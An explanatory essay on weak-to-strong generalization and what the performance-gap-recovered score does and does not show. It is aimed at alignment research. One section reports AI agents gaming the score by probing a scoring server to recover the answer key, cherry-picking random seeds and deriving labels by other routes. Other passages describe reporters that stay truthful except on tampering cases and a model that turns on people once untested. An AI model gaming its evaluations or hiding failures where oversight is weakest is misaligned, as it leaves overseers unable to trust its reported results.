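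Hase and colleagues avoid this by measuring improvement over the untuned model instead of over a weak supervisor. Their score, the supervision gap recovered, compares easy training questions with hard ones. They say they depart from PGR because an untuned strong model can greatly outperform a trained weak one, as it did in their experiments.

Their recovery rates of 70–100% are therefore not directly comparable with PGRs of the same size. The easy questions have correct labels, so the score doesn't measure whether a student overcame a supervisor's mistakes. The untuned strong model could also serve as the baseline in a weak-to-strong experiment. Suppose the supervisor scores 70%, the untuned strong model 80%, the student 82% and the ceiling 90%. PGR is 0.6, but the student has closed only 2 of the 10 points between the untuned model and the ceiling, or 0.2.

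This baseline can be low because the untuned model answers in the wrong format, in which case almost any examples would help. Hase and colleagues checked for this by giving models trivially simple examples in the right format. Accuracy on hard questions still varied with the difficulty of the examples, so format was not the whole explanation. The choice of prompt also affects the baseline, and dividing by a small gap magnifies errors, as it does in PGR.

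### Skipping the weak supervisor

Somebody had to supply correct labels to train the weak supervisor in the first place. Those labels could have gone straight to the strong model. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, turn this alternative into a score, the outperforming ratio:

$$
\text{outperforming ratio}=\frac{\text{error of the strong model trained on the supervisor's clean labels}}{\text{error of the weakly supervised student}}
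$$

Error here is the average squared distance from the true values. A ratio below 1 means that training the strong model directly would have given better results with less computation.

Dong and colleagues study a simplified case in which each model predicts a number from a limited set of features. Let the weak model use *d*<sub>w</sub> features and the strong model *d*<sub>s</sub>, with an overlap of *d*<sub>o</sub>. The supervisor learns from *n* clean but noisy labels, where the noise has variance σ², and the student from *N* labels by the supervisor. If both models can represent the task almost perfectly, the errors are close to

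$$
\text{supervisor: }\frac{\sigma^2 d_w}{n-d_w-1}\qquad
\text{student: }\frac{\sigma^2\left(d_o+\frac{d_s}{N}(d_w-d_o)\right)}{n-d_w-1}\qquad
\text{direct training: }\frac{\sigma^2 d_s}{n-d_s-1}
$$

Their simulations use 200 features for the weak model and 100 for the strong one. Putting 401 clean labels and 10,000 weak labels into the formulas gives these results, with errors as multiples of σ²:

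| Overlap | Supervisor | Student | Direct training | PGR | Outperforming ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 features | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 10 features | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 5.6 |

With a large overlap, the student more than halves its supervisor's error and has a respectable PGR, but the weak supervisor was unnecessary. With a small overlap, using the weak supervisor works much better than training directly on the clean labels. The simulations show the same contrast, but the advantage in the second case shrinks as the number of clean labels grows, until direct training does better.

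The outperforming ratio is useful to someone who has a few correct labels and wants to use them well, but much less useful for studying how to supervise a model on questions nobody can answer. Many weak-to-strong experiments would look pointless if judged by it. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained the supervisor on the correct labels of half of each dataset. Training the strong model directly on that half would presumably have produced something close to the ceiling, so any student well below the ceiling would have an outperforming ratio below 1. That isn't a flaw in the experiment, because the small model stands in for people who cannot give correct labels for the strong model's task at all.

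### Beating the supervisor, the best supervisor or neither

With several weak supervisors, a student has more than one baseline to beat. Li and Cai compare a student with the labels it trained on (which may be a weighted mixture of several supervisors' answers), the best single supervisor, and the same student trained on correct labels. They prove that success against one of these does not imply success against another. PGR measures the student against the best single supervisor only if that supervisor supplied the labels.

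One of their examples is small enough to work through. Every case has three features, *u*, *z* and *v*, each of which is +1 or −1 at random. The true value is ½*u* + *v*. Supervisor 1 answers 2*u* + *z* + *v*, and supervisor 2 answers −2*u* + *z* − *v*. The student can use *u* and *z* but cannot see *v*, so it learns whatever part of its labels depends on those two. Trained on correct labels, it would learn ½*u* and have a mean squared error of 1. The errors of the other students follow from the same arithmetic:

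| Labels from | Error of labels | Error of student | Beats its labels? | Beats the best supervisor (3.25)? | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 8.25 | Yes | No | 0.29 |
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 4.25 | No | No | −0.44 |
| Mixture of both, 5 to 3 in favour of supervisor 1 | 1.56 | 2.00 | No | Yes | −0.78 |

PGR ranks these students in reverse order of accuracy. The student with the largest errors scores best because its supervisor was so inaccurate that the student had plenty of room to improve. The student with the smallest errors scores worst because its answers were less accurate than the labels it was trained on.

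Li and Cai then reverse the sign of the true value but keep the supervisors' answers the same. The students' answers also stay the same, because their labels have not changed. Now the student of supervisor 1 has a lower error than its labels (8.25 against 11.25), and the student of supervisor 2 does not. Nobody could distinguish the two situations using only the answers, however many unlabelled examples they had.

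## Whether a high score shows that a direct translator was learned

The step from a high PGR to a direct translator rests on five premises:

1. A supervisor imitator would score 0.
2. This student scores close to 1.
3. The labels used to mark the test are true.
4. No correct labels reached the student or guided the choice of training method.
5. The test questions resemble the ones for which people will need the student.
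6. Therefore the student is a direct translator.

The argument also assumes that every student is either an exact copy of its supervisor or a direct translator. Burns and colleagues don't make this argument. They write that supervising superhuman models in high-stakes settings will require an extremely high degree of trust, which strong benchmark results alone won't provide.

### What a positive score rules out

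An exact copy of the supervisor scores 0, so a student with a positive PGR is not an exact copy, at least on questions like those in the test. This holds even if some test labels are wrong, because an exact copy would match any set of labels exactly as often as the supervisor does.

The score also falls in practice when a model imitates its supervisor. Burns and colleagues made copying easy by writing the supervisor's verdict into every prompt. Plain training then gave an average PGR of 0.002, almost exactly the value expected of a copy, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks.

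A student also could not earn a high score by disagreeing with its supervisor at random. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, random changes introduce seven errors for every three they fix. Suppose a student changes 30% of the supervisor's answers and raises accuracy from 70% to 90%. Then it fixed errors in 25% of the answers and introduced errors in only 5%. The student must have had some information about which of the supervisor's answers were wrong.

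The strong model's pretraining is an obvious source of that information. If a student corrects most of its supervisor's errors on a difficult task, we can reasonably suspect that it is using what it learned there. But a student can also correct many errors just by learning the answers its supervisor usually gives.

### An imitator that scores 0.8

In an invented example, a reviewer labels programs as safe or unsafe and gets 70% of them right. The reviewer mislabels another 20% for reasons unrelated to the program, such as tiredness or clicking the wrong button. The last 10% contain a kind of bug that the reviewer always overlooks. A strong model trained on correct labels reaches 95% accuracy.

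A student trained on the reviewer's labels cannot predict the slips, because nothing in a program indicates when one will happen. Its best prediction is the label that the reviewer would usually give to such a program. That label is correct wherever the reviewer merely slipped, and wrong on every program with the overlooked bug. The student's accuracy is therefore 90%, and

$$
\text{PGR}=\frac{90-70}{95-70}=0.8
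$$

This student is fully a supervisor imitator, since it answers as the reviewer would and approves every program with the overlooked bug. The first premise is true only of a student that also reproduces the reviewer's slips.

If a share *e* of the test consists of random errors, and the student learns the supervisor's usual answer perfectly, its PGR is *e* divided by the gap between supervisor and ceiling. With the supervisor at 70% and the ceiling at 95%, the same kind of student can get almost any score:

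| Random errors | Systematic errors | Student's accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 70% | 0 |
| 10% | 20% | 80% | 0.4 |
| 20% | 10% | 90% | 0.8 |
| 25% | 5% | 95% | 1.0 |

The student behaves the same way in every row, and only the supervisor's mistakes change. In the bottom row, the student matches the ceiling while still repeating every systematic error the supervisor makes.

Burns and colleagues produced something close to this student in a small experiment. They trained a simple classifier, the weak supervisor, on only the first 300 features of a language model's internal representation of a set of science questions. Then they added random errors to the supervisor's labels and trained a student on those labels with access to all the features. The student was more accurate than the labels it learned from, but even with the extra features, it only came close to the accuracy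 the supervisor had before the errors were added.

A small model used as a supervisor normally gives the same answer each time it sees a question, but its errors can still be random to the student if the student can't predict them from the question. The usual-answer imitator is therefore a serious possibility in ordinary weak-to-strong experiments too, and we can't use PGR to rule it out unless we know how many of the supervisor's errors are systematic.

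### A reporter that fails only where it matters

Another hypothetical student is based on the SmartVault example. Suppose a person watching the camera footage judges correctly in 70% of cases whether the diamond is still there. The person is wrong in 29% of cases for a harmless reason, such as poor lighting, and in the remaining 1% because somebody has tampered with the camera. The ceiling model is always right.

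The student's answers reflect the model's latent knowledge whenever the lighting is poor, but in the tampering cases they reflect what the person would conclude from the footage. The student corrects 29 of the 30 points of error, so its PGR is 29/30, or 0.97. However, it can't expose a thief competent enough to tamper, which was the only reason to want the reporter.

PGR weights each kind of error by its frequency in the test. If this student makes no new errors and the ceiling is perfect, its PGR is one minus the share of supervisor errors that involve tampering. People would probably consult the reporter most often when they suspected tampering. The same student would score 0.5 if half of the supervisor's errors in actual use involved tampering, and 0 if all of them did.

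A student could be truthful everywhere except in the cases that matter, because those cases can differ from the rest in ways that affect training. For example, the model may represent "the room is dark" in a form that is easy to turn into an answer, but have no equally convenient representation of an unfamiliar method of tampering. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, an essay on how the method fits into wider alignment plans, raises a more worrying possibility. It calls using the method on tasks without correct answers a "leap of faith on generalization", and adds that a superhuman model should be expected to understand when people are taking that leap, which makes it a natural moment for the model to turn on them. Such a model could be truthful on every question with a checkable answer, and so have an excellent PGR.

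Testing the important cases separately is the obvious remedy, but it requires many cases. If a student fails on a share *p* of the relevant cases, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent ones is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 cases, that is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 0.05. So a perfect record on 300 cases is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a failure rate of about 1%.

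| Relevant cases, all answered correctly | Failure rate that remains possible (95% level) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A test of 1,000 questions in which 1% involve tampering contains about ten such cases, so even a perfect result on them would be weak evidence. Getting 300 cases would require 30,000 questions drawn in the same way, or a deliberate search for tampering cases. The bound also assumes that the tested cases are a random sample of those that will arise in use, which is false if a thief looks for the method of tampering most likely to fool the system.

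### From small models to people

A test with many important cases can still mislead if the supervisor in the experiment makes different mistakes from the one used in practice. Burns and colleagues regard this as one of the two main differences between their experiment and the future problem. Their student models were not pretrained to predict the mistakes of small language models. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, particularly if they learn from large amounts of human writing, so imitating a human supervisor might be easier for them. Burns and colleagues warn that this could make today's results look better than they should.

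Putting the supervisor's verdict in the prompt made imitation easy, and this alone removed almost all of the gain from plain training, with the same questions and student models as before. The experiment is an extreme case, because no real model can read off a person's opinion about every new question, but it gives an idea of how much could be lost. The team suggests checking the analogy more directly by having children of about eight or nine supervise the strongest current models.

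*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that nobody can safely deploy an advanced system where it could do serious harm just to find out whether it misbehaves. Researchers have to measure something else, such as honesty on a benchmark, and then judge how much the result shows about the dangerous situation. The paper counts this judgement among the tasks on which people are systematically unreliable and for which no clear standard of success exists. People may therefore misjudge whether a test resembles the cases that matter, and not notice.

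*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports on AI agents that try to correct ten known kinds of misbehaviour. It describes its evaluations as only proxies for misalignment in deployment. It also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. A student's PGR has the same limitation, since training after the test could change how the student answers.

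### Predicting what people would say

For many tasks, the "correct" labels are human judgements. When a small model replaces the human supervisor on these tasks, the model being tested is scored against human opinion, which is what it was supposed to avoid imitating in the original problem.

Suppose a student answers every question with what most people would say. It corrects its weak supervisor wherever the supervisor departs from human opinion, so it isn't imitating the supervisor. If the labels used for scoring record human opinion, the student gets every answer right, and its PGR is 1 as long as the ceiling model has learned to predict those labels equally well. But the student is a human simulator, the kind of reporter that research on eliciting latent knowledge set out to avoid.

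Where people are mistaken, such a student can even beat a direct translator. Suppose, as another invented case, that people share a mistake on 4% of the test questions and that the labels include it. The weak supervisor matches the labels on 70% of the questions, while the ceiling and the consensus predictor both match them on all of them. A direct translator whose model knows the truth matches them on only 96%. The two students then score

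$$
\text{consensus predictor: }\frac{100-70}{100-70}=1
\qquad
\text{direct translator: }\frac{96-70}{100-70}\approx 0.87
$$

Sometimes nearly everyone in a field makes the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light waves. A benchmark compiled by those physicists would have marked it wrong to deny that the aether existed.

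The labels in Burns and colleagues' reward modelling task record human labellers' preferences, so the task measures agreement with human opinion by design. A PGR of 1 would mean that the student predicts the labellers' choices as well as a large model trained on those choices. It would not show whether the student recognizes a persuasive but false response that the labellers liked.

It is fair to say that a model trained on human preferences is supposed to learn those preferences when people understand what they are comparing, such as two versions of a birthday greeting. This is much less reassuring when the responses are two long programs and the labellers' preference stands in for a judgement about which is safe, because the preference is then useful only to the extent that the labellers can tell which program is safe.

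In practice, the students in that experiment reached a PGR of only about 0.3–0.4, even with extra training on the text of the responses and with correct labels used to decide when to stop training. The AI agents' much higher score of 0.97 was also for predicting preferences between chat responses. It is good evidence that weak labels can train a strong predictor of preferences, but weaker evidence that the predictor is a direct translator.

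Some tasks avoid the problem because their labels don't depend on what people think. The labels for the chess puzzles are the best moves. The training data for Burns and colleagues' models included games by players rated 1800 or higher, but the moves in those games are often not the best ones. A student that only predicted what such players would do would lose points on puzzles those players get wrong. Mathematics problems with known answers and programs that can be run have the same advantage. Such labels are harder to find for safety or honesty. EleutherAI's team concludes that even if a model happens to generalize as hoped, confirming it takes a source of truth more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

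### Letting the answer key choose the method

A student can benefit from correct labels even if it never trains on them. Researchers who try several training methods and keep the one with the highest PGR are using correct labels to choose the method, which they couldn't do for a task without known answers.

Burns and colleagues measured how one such choice, when to stop training, affects PGR. During training, a student often improves at first and then gets worse as it picks up more of the supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy on the correct labels was highest raised PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with using the weak labels to decide when to stop. For reward modelling, the improvement was about 5 points. The team calls using the correct labels to decide when to stop "cheating" and does not count it as a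 valid method.

Correct labels also influenced the main experiments in less obvious ways. The team checked its methods against the correct answers many times during development, though it kept its largest model and about half of the language tasks out of that process as a safeguard. The confidence loss also set the threshold for rounding the student's answers so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes", which was the right proportion because the team had balanced the datasets beforehand. This threshold made little difference for most models and tasks, but it helped a good deal in a few cases. These uses of the labels don't make the reported gains spurious, though some gains might be smaller for someone who had no correct labels at all.

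Wen and colleagues gave their AI agents PGR as an explicit target, which put the score under much more optimization pressure. The agents, copies of Claude Opus 4.6, could not see the correct labels for the training or test questions, but they could send predictions to a remote server as often as they liked and receive a PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods.

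The agents found several ways to raise the score without solving the intended problem:

- On mathematics questions, they noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often the correct one.
- On programming questions, they grouped the solutions by the language model that had probably written them, and worked out which groups were more often correct.
- They also wrote tests for the programs and ran them, which gave them the labels without using either the weak supervisor or the strong student.
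- They trained models with many random seeds (the starting values for the random choices in training), kept the one with the best score, and in an extreme case used it to train the next generation of models.
- They changed a single prediction, submitted the whole set again and checked whether the score went up or down, which revealed the correct answer to that question.

The last trick works because of how PGR is calculated. On a test of 1,000 questions with a gap of 20 percentage points, changing one answer raises PGR by 0.005 if the new answer is right and lowers it by 0.005 if it is wrong. The agents used the trick on the five questions they were least sure about, which could add at most 0.025 in this example. But with unlimited submissions, they could use it to recover the entire answer key.

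Choosing the best random seed is less blatant and harder to avoid. Suppose 100 training runs are equally good, but their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.03. The best will typically score about 0.075 above the average, so a researcher who reports only that run gains that 0.075 through luck.

Wen and colleagues predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the team tried to block them. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Testing on data from a different source didn't reliably help, because methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and programming data also worked on the final test data. For example, the most frequent answer to a harder mathematics problem may still be correct.

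A student that learned to choose the most frequent answer would be neither a supervisor imitator nor a direct translator. It would score highly on questions where that rule works, without assessing the mathematics.

Anthropic states that it detected and disqualified the gamed entries, so the 0.97 is not simply a product of cheating. But the agents had repeatedly used the same test to choose their methods, so a result on new data is better evidence. The best method, which the agents developed on chat data, reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics. The researchers adjusted its settings for the transfer but not the method itself, so it is unlikely to depend on a trick tailored to the mathematics questions. The second method they transferred reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on programming worse.

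Heavy optimization for a high score also makes that score weaker evidence that a direct translator was learned. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when AI systems produce research under pressure to win human approval, the remaining errors will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Similarly, a search for high PGR filters out methods whose faults lower the score, leaving those whose faults don't affect it. A mixed reporter that fails only on rare or untested questions has such a fault.

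### What each score excludes

If the test is large enough that we can ignore chance, each range of scores still rules out some students. In the table, "exact copy" means a student that gives the supervisor's answer to every test question.

| PGR | Ruled out | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | An exact copy; an imitator of the supervisor's usual answers, if most of the supervisor's errors are systematic | A direct translator; a mixed reporter; a usual-answer imitator, if most errors are random; a consensus predictor, if people wrote the labels; a student that relies on a shortcut in the data |
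| About 0.5 | An exact copy; a direct translator, if the ceiling measures what the model knew | A partly successful translator; a mixed reporter; a usual-answer imitator |
| 0 | A direct translator, on the same condition; a usual-answer imitator, if many errors are random | An exact copy; a student whose corrections and new errors cancel out |

A high score is strong evidence against exact copying but much weaker evidence for direct translation. Suppose a researcher initially thinks a direct translator and a mixed reporter are equally likely. Either could well score about 0.97, since a real translator would probably also fall slightly short of its ceiling because of imperfect training. After seeing that score, the researcher would still be about as unsure which one the model had learned.

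Low scores are also hard to interpret. EleutherAI's team trained probes on the strong model's activations, using the weak supervisor's labels, to try to recover the correct answers. On some datasets the probes' PGRs were so low that the team left them off its graph. Exactly copying the supervisor would give a PGR of 0, so it can't explain a score far below 0. The probes may have been a poor way to extract what the model knew.

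Wen and colleagues suspect a similar failure in their unsuccessful trial on Claude Sonnet 4. They had asked the model to choose between two responses without reasoning first, and the resulting preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They think a better way of asking might have worked. The agents' second method failed on programming questions because it relied heavily on what the strong student could do before training, and the student was much worse at judging programs than mathematics.

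## Why a student trained to copy can beat its supervisor

Plain training rewards the student only for matching the weak labels. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data this should produce a perfect imitation of the supervisor, and so a PGR of 0. The positive scores in their experiments must then depend on limited data, limited training, or some limit to what the student can fit. The cause matters because a student that fails to copy its supervisor hasn't necessarily learned to answer truthfully.

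The argument holds only if the supervisor's answers depend on nothing but the input and the student can compute the same answers. A larger model can't always do this. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, a 2025 essay on the forum site GreaterWrong, compares the problem to emulating an old games console, which takes far more computing power than the console had. The essay still predicts that the student will end up copying its supervisor once it is strong enough and has enough weak labels.

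### The student as a projection

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) works out how much a student can gain solely from being unable to match its supervisor. The models in the paper predict a number, such as how soluble a molecule is, and error is the average squared difference between the predicted and true values. The student keeps its internal features from pretraining and learns only how to combine them.

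Call the true function *f*, the supervisor's function *g* and the student's function *s*. Let *V* be the set of all functions the student could learn. Two assumptions carry the result. The truth *f* belongs to *V*, and *V* is convex, which means that a weighted average of any two functions in *V* is also in *V*. Training the final linear layer of a network satisfies the convexity condition. The supervisor's function *g* can lie anywhere. With unlimited weak labels, the student ends up at the point of *V* closest to *g*, which mathematicians call the projection of *g* onto *V*:

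```
            g   supervisor
            |\
            | \
            |  \
          4 |   \ 5
            |    \
            |     \
   ---------s------f---------   V: what the student can learn
        student 3  truth
```

Error is squared distance, so in this drawing the supervisor's error is 25 and the student's is 9. The squared distance between student and supervisor, which Charikar and colleagues call the misfit, is 16. Here it equals the student's improvement. The strong ceiling reaches *f* and has no error, so the PGR, calculated from errors instead of accuracies, is 16/25, or 0.64.

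In general, the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit:

$$
\|s-f\|^2\;\le\;\|g-f\|^2-\|s-g\|^2
$$

To prove it, expand the supervisor's error around the student:

$$
\|g-f\|^2=\|g-s\|^2+\|s-f\|^2+2\langle g-s,\;s-f\rangle
$$

The inequality holds if the last term is not negative. Suppose the student moves a small fraction *t* of the way from *s* towards *f*. It stays inside *V*, because *V* is convex, so it can't get closer to *g* than it was at *s*:

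$$
\|g-s-t(f-s)\|^2\ge\|g-s\|^2
\quad\Rightarrow\quad
2\langle g-s,\;s-f\rangle+t\,\|f-s\|^2\ge 0
$$

Letting *t* shrink to zero leaves the term we needed. If *V* is a flat space, as in the drawing, the improvement equals the misfit. If the student is at a boundary of *V*, the improvement can be larger than the misfit.

Training makes *s* the closest match to the supervisor that the student's features allow. The same supervisor would produce the same *s* even if the truth were different. The student improves on its supervisor only because the truth happens to lie in *V* and some of the supervisor's error does not. The student in the drawing has a PGR of 0.64 even though it imitates its supervisor as closely as it can.

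Charikar and colleagues tested the relation on artificial data and on three sets of molecular measurements, and found that the gain was close to the misfit. On one of the molecular sets, they compared students of eight different supervisors. Subtracting the misfit from each supervisor's error correctly identified the best student, but it underestimated the errors of all eight students. For the best one, it gave 0.90, while the actual error was 1.07. This is consistent with the theory, which adds correction terms when the student can't quite represent the truth or has seen only a limited sample.

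When the researchers swapped the two models, so that the better one supervised the worse one, the misfit matched how much worse the student did than its supervisor, instead of how much better. A large disagreement with the supervisor is a good sign only if the student has the better features. The larger model doesn't always have them. In another test, the researchers gave both networks much less pretraining data, and the eight-layer network learned worse features than the two-layer one and behaved like the weak model.

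Most PGR experiments use yes-or-no questions, which the original theorem doesn't cover. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends it to a family of error measures that includes cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. Cross-entropy depends on the probability the model gives to the right answer, so a student can improve its cross-entropy without becoming more accurate, for example by raising that probability from 20% to 40%. The extended theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a positive PGR.

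### Inherited and filtered errors

Real students can't always represent the truth. Li and Cai drop that assumption and split the supervisor's error into two parts. The student inherits the part that its own features can express and filters out the rest. If *A* is the error that the student would have even with correct labels, then for a student that works by projection

$$
\text{student's error}=A+\text{inherited part}
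\qquad
\text{gain}=\text{filtered part}-A
$$

Dividing the gain by the gap between supervisor and ceiling gives

$$
\text{PGR}=1-\frac{\text{inherited part}}{\text{supervisor's error}-A}
$$

This explains their two situations with equally accurate supervisors, whose students scored 0.67 and −0.33. In both, the supervisors' average error is 5, made up of a part of size 4 and a part of size 1, and *A* is 2:

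| | Inherited | Filtered | Student's error | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student can't express the larger part | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Student can express the larger part | 4 | 1 | 6 | −0.33 |

If the supervisor's error is 5, the student's error could in principle be anything from 2 to 7. Li and Cai prove that even knowing exactly how large several supervisors' errors are, and how they overlap, isn't enough to determine whether a student will improve on them.

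A student may beat its supervisor for reasons that have little to do with honesty. Suppose a reviewer of computer programs distrusts one programmer, for reasons unrelated to safety, and often labels that programmer's work unsafe. A student trained on these labels sees the programs without their authors' names. If nothing in the code reveals the author, the student can't reproduce the prejudice and will be more accurate than the reviewer. If researchers repeat the training with the names included, the student can learn the prejudice, which lowers its PGR even though it has learned just as much about which programs are safe.

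*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) describes students that fit every weak label, including the mistakes, and still avoid those mistakes on new examples. The paper separates a model's main features, which vary in a consistent way across the data, from a remainder that is nearly unique to each example. A student can use the remainder to memorize a wrong label with little effect on its other answers. It repeats an error on new examples only if it learns the error through its main features.

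Xue and colleagues turned this into a measure that compares the two models' features and needs no correct labels. The measure correlated strongly with the students' performance in experiments on molecules and language tasks, and those experiments included 52 large language models. So there is good evidence that a student's features help determine which errors it inherits. Those features come from pretraining, so a student pretrained differently could inherit different errors.

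### Accuracy that rises and then falls

If a student beats its supervisor partly because its training is limited, more training should make it worse. Burns and colleagues found that when the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy on the correct labels often rose at first, then started to fall well before the end of its first pass through the training examples. When the gap was small, accuracy typically kept rising until the end of training.

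Models usually overfit by memorizing examples they have seen many times. Here the student had not yet seen any example twice, so it must have learned a general pattern in the labels that hurt its answers to new questions. The supervisor's errors are the obvious candidate. The fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the student learned them, because training might have damaged its grasp of the task and produced errors that the supervisor would not make.

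Stopping at the best moment raised PGR by about 15 points on language tasks and 5 on reward modelling, which roughly indicates how much the student loses by training past that point. The confidence loss reduced this problem. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the advantage of using correct labels rather than weak labels to choose when to stop fell from about 15 points to about 5.

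*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows in a simplified model how a student can learn the task before it learns its supervisor's errors. The artificial data resemble pictures in which some features are easy to use and others are hard. For example, a dog's face might be easier to recognize than its tail. The supervisor is a linear network that can use only the easy features, so it does no better than chance on pictures that have only hard ones. The student is a two-layer network that can use both.

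Many pictures show both a face and a tail. The supervisor labels these correctly because of the face, and the student learns from them that the tail is also a sign of a dog. It can then recognize a dog from the tail alone, even though the supervisor mislabels half of the pictures that show only a tail. Oh and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data, the student reaches almost perfect accuracy on new pictures while still disagreeing with a substantial share of its training labels. In their experiments, training the student until it matched all those labels brought its error back to nearly the supervisor's level.

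This student started from random settings, with no pretraining, so it had no latent knowledge for the weak labels to bring out. It first learned a pattern that was common and consistent in the labels, and in this case the pattern was also true. If the supervisor had consistently mistaken foxes' tails for dogs' tails, that error would also have been a consistent pattern, and nothing in this mechanism would have stopped the student from learning it.

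### The number of weak labels

A student can also beat its supervisor when it is no stronger than the supervisor and doesn't stop training early. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a supervisor and a student that are identical linear models with *p* adjustable coefficients. The supervisor learns from correct labels with noise added. The student then learns from *m* examples labelled by the supervisor, and fits them exactly.

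If *m* is at least *p*, the labels determine every coefficient, so the student copies the supervisor exactly. With fewer labels, many sets of coefficients fit, and the training rule picks the smallest. The student then keeps the part of the supervisor's solution that its examples reveal and sets the rest to zero. This discards some of what the supervisor got right along with some of its noise. The student beats the supervisor if it loses more noise than signal, which can happen when the data vary much more in some directions than in others. If the data vary equally in all directions, the student can't improve on the supervisor.

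Zeinalpour and Najafi simulated this with 400 coefficients and 200 correct labels for the supervisor. The results depended on how noisy those labels were and on how unevenly the data varied:

| Setting | Student worse than supervisor | Student better |
|---|---|---|
| Less uneven data, less noise | Up to about 17 weak labels | Above that, until the gain vanishes at 400 |
| More uneven data, more noise | About 3 to 29 weak labels | 1 or 2 weak labels, and again from about 30 until the gain vanishes at 400 |

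In a second model, the student has its own set of features, which can limit it. When they do, more weak labels help. In one simulation with 400 inputs, a student with 320 features overtook its supervisor only after about 760 weak labels, and the theory predicts that it would stay ahead however many more it received. With unlimited labels, such a student is a projection like the one Charikar and colleagues describe. If both the features and the labels outnumber the inputs, the student is again an exact copy of its supervisor.

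These are linear models, so the thresholds don't carry over to a language model, though the general shape might. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding more labels from the teacher eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the student was much more capable. Two experiments with the same models and task could therefore produce different PGRs because one used more weak labels.

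### When the true task is easier to learn

In the explanations so far, the student improves because something interferes with copying. Burns and colleagues suggest a more hopeful explanation, in which the weak labels only have to show a pretrained model which of the tasks it already knows it should do. The model would then learn that task much more naturally than the supervisor's particular mistakes.

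The GreaterWrong essay compares this to learning from a textbook full of typos. A student who expects grammatical sentences can't predict the typos and learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught. In Lang and colleagues' theory, a student that tends to treat similar examples alike can't copy an isolated mistake without also getting the neighbouring examples wrong, which the supervisor labelled correctly.

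In the OpenAI experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, although they had more capacity to copy them. This favours the explanation that students lean towards the truth over the explanation that they lack the capacity to copy. But Burns and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models had trouble matching other models' predictions even when they were easily large enough, so copying another network may be hard whether or not the student leans towards the truth.

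A preference of this kind would delay copying without ruling it out. Imagine an ideal learner that considers only two explanations of its labels. Either they are the truth with random mistakes, or they are exactly what the supervisor would say. The learner starts out favouring the truth, because describing the supervisor's mistakes takes *B* extra bits of information. If the supervisor is right on a share *w* of the examples, each label shifts the evidence towards copying by a fixed amount on average, and copying becomes the better explanation after about

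$$
N\approx\frac{B}{-w\log_2 w-(1-w)\log_2(1-w)}
$$

labels. Take a supervisor that is right 70% of the time and whose errors are so irregular that describing them takes a million bits. The learner would need about 1.1 million labels before it switched to copying, and in any smaller experiment it would look like a student with a firm preference for the truth. Now take a supervisor whose only fault is to overlook one kind of bug, which affects 10% of programs. If that fault takes 50 bits to describe, the learner switches after about 107 labels.

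Neural networks are not ideal learners, so the figures are only illustrative, but they fit Burns and colleagues' warning that people may be easier to imitate than small models. This is because pretraining on human writing would make *B* smaller for common human mistakes. The GreaterWrong essay raises a similar worry that a weak model would be much easier to mimic if the strong model's pretraining data contained a lot of text written by that future supervisor.

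The more hopeful explanation also depends on pretraining having covered the task. Burns and colleagues warn that a future model's superhuman knowledge might be harder to elicit, because no human text would demonstrate it. The essay concludes that, if this explanation is right, weak labels can elicit roughly the best performance found in the pretraining data, but no more. As a remedy for copying, it proposes limiting the total influence of the weak labels, so that each new label counts for less and no number of them can outweigh what the student learned before.

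### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations predict different results when researchers increase the number of weak labels or the length of training:

| Source of the gain | PGR with many more weak labels | PGR with much longer training on the same labels |
|---|---|---|
| Too few labels to pin down the supervisor's answers | Falls towards 0 | Stays about the same |
| Too little training | Falls towards 0 if training grows with the data | Falls |
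| The student can't reproduce the errors | Levels off above 0 | Stays about the same |
| The true task is easier to learn, but the errors are learnable | Stays high for longer, then falls | Falls slowly, if at all |

A PGR that fell quickly to 0 would count against both of the last two explanations. A PGR that stayed high would not distinguish between them until someone checked whether the student could have learned the supervisor's errors. To check, researchers could train another copy of the strong model to predict which answers the supervisor gets wrong. If that copy succeeded with the same number of examples, the student could have learned the errors too. An ordinary student that still kept a high PGR would then be much stronger evidence of a preference for the true task than a high PGR alone.

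The OpenAI results contain part of the first comparison. During a student's first pass through the data, every training step uses new examples, so the accuracy curve shows the combined effect of more labels and more training. The curve turned down when the gap between student and supervisor was large, as expected if the gain came from unfinished copying, but not when the gap was small.

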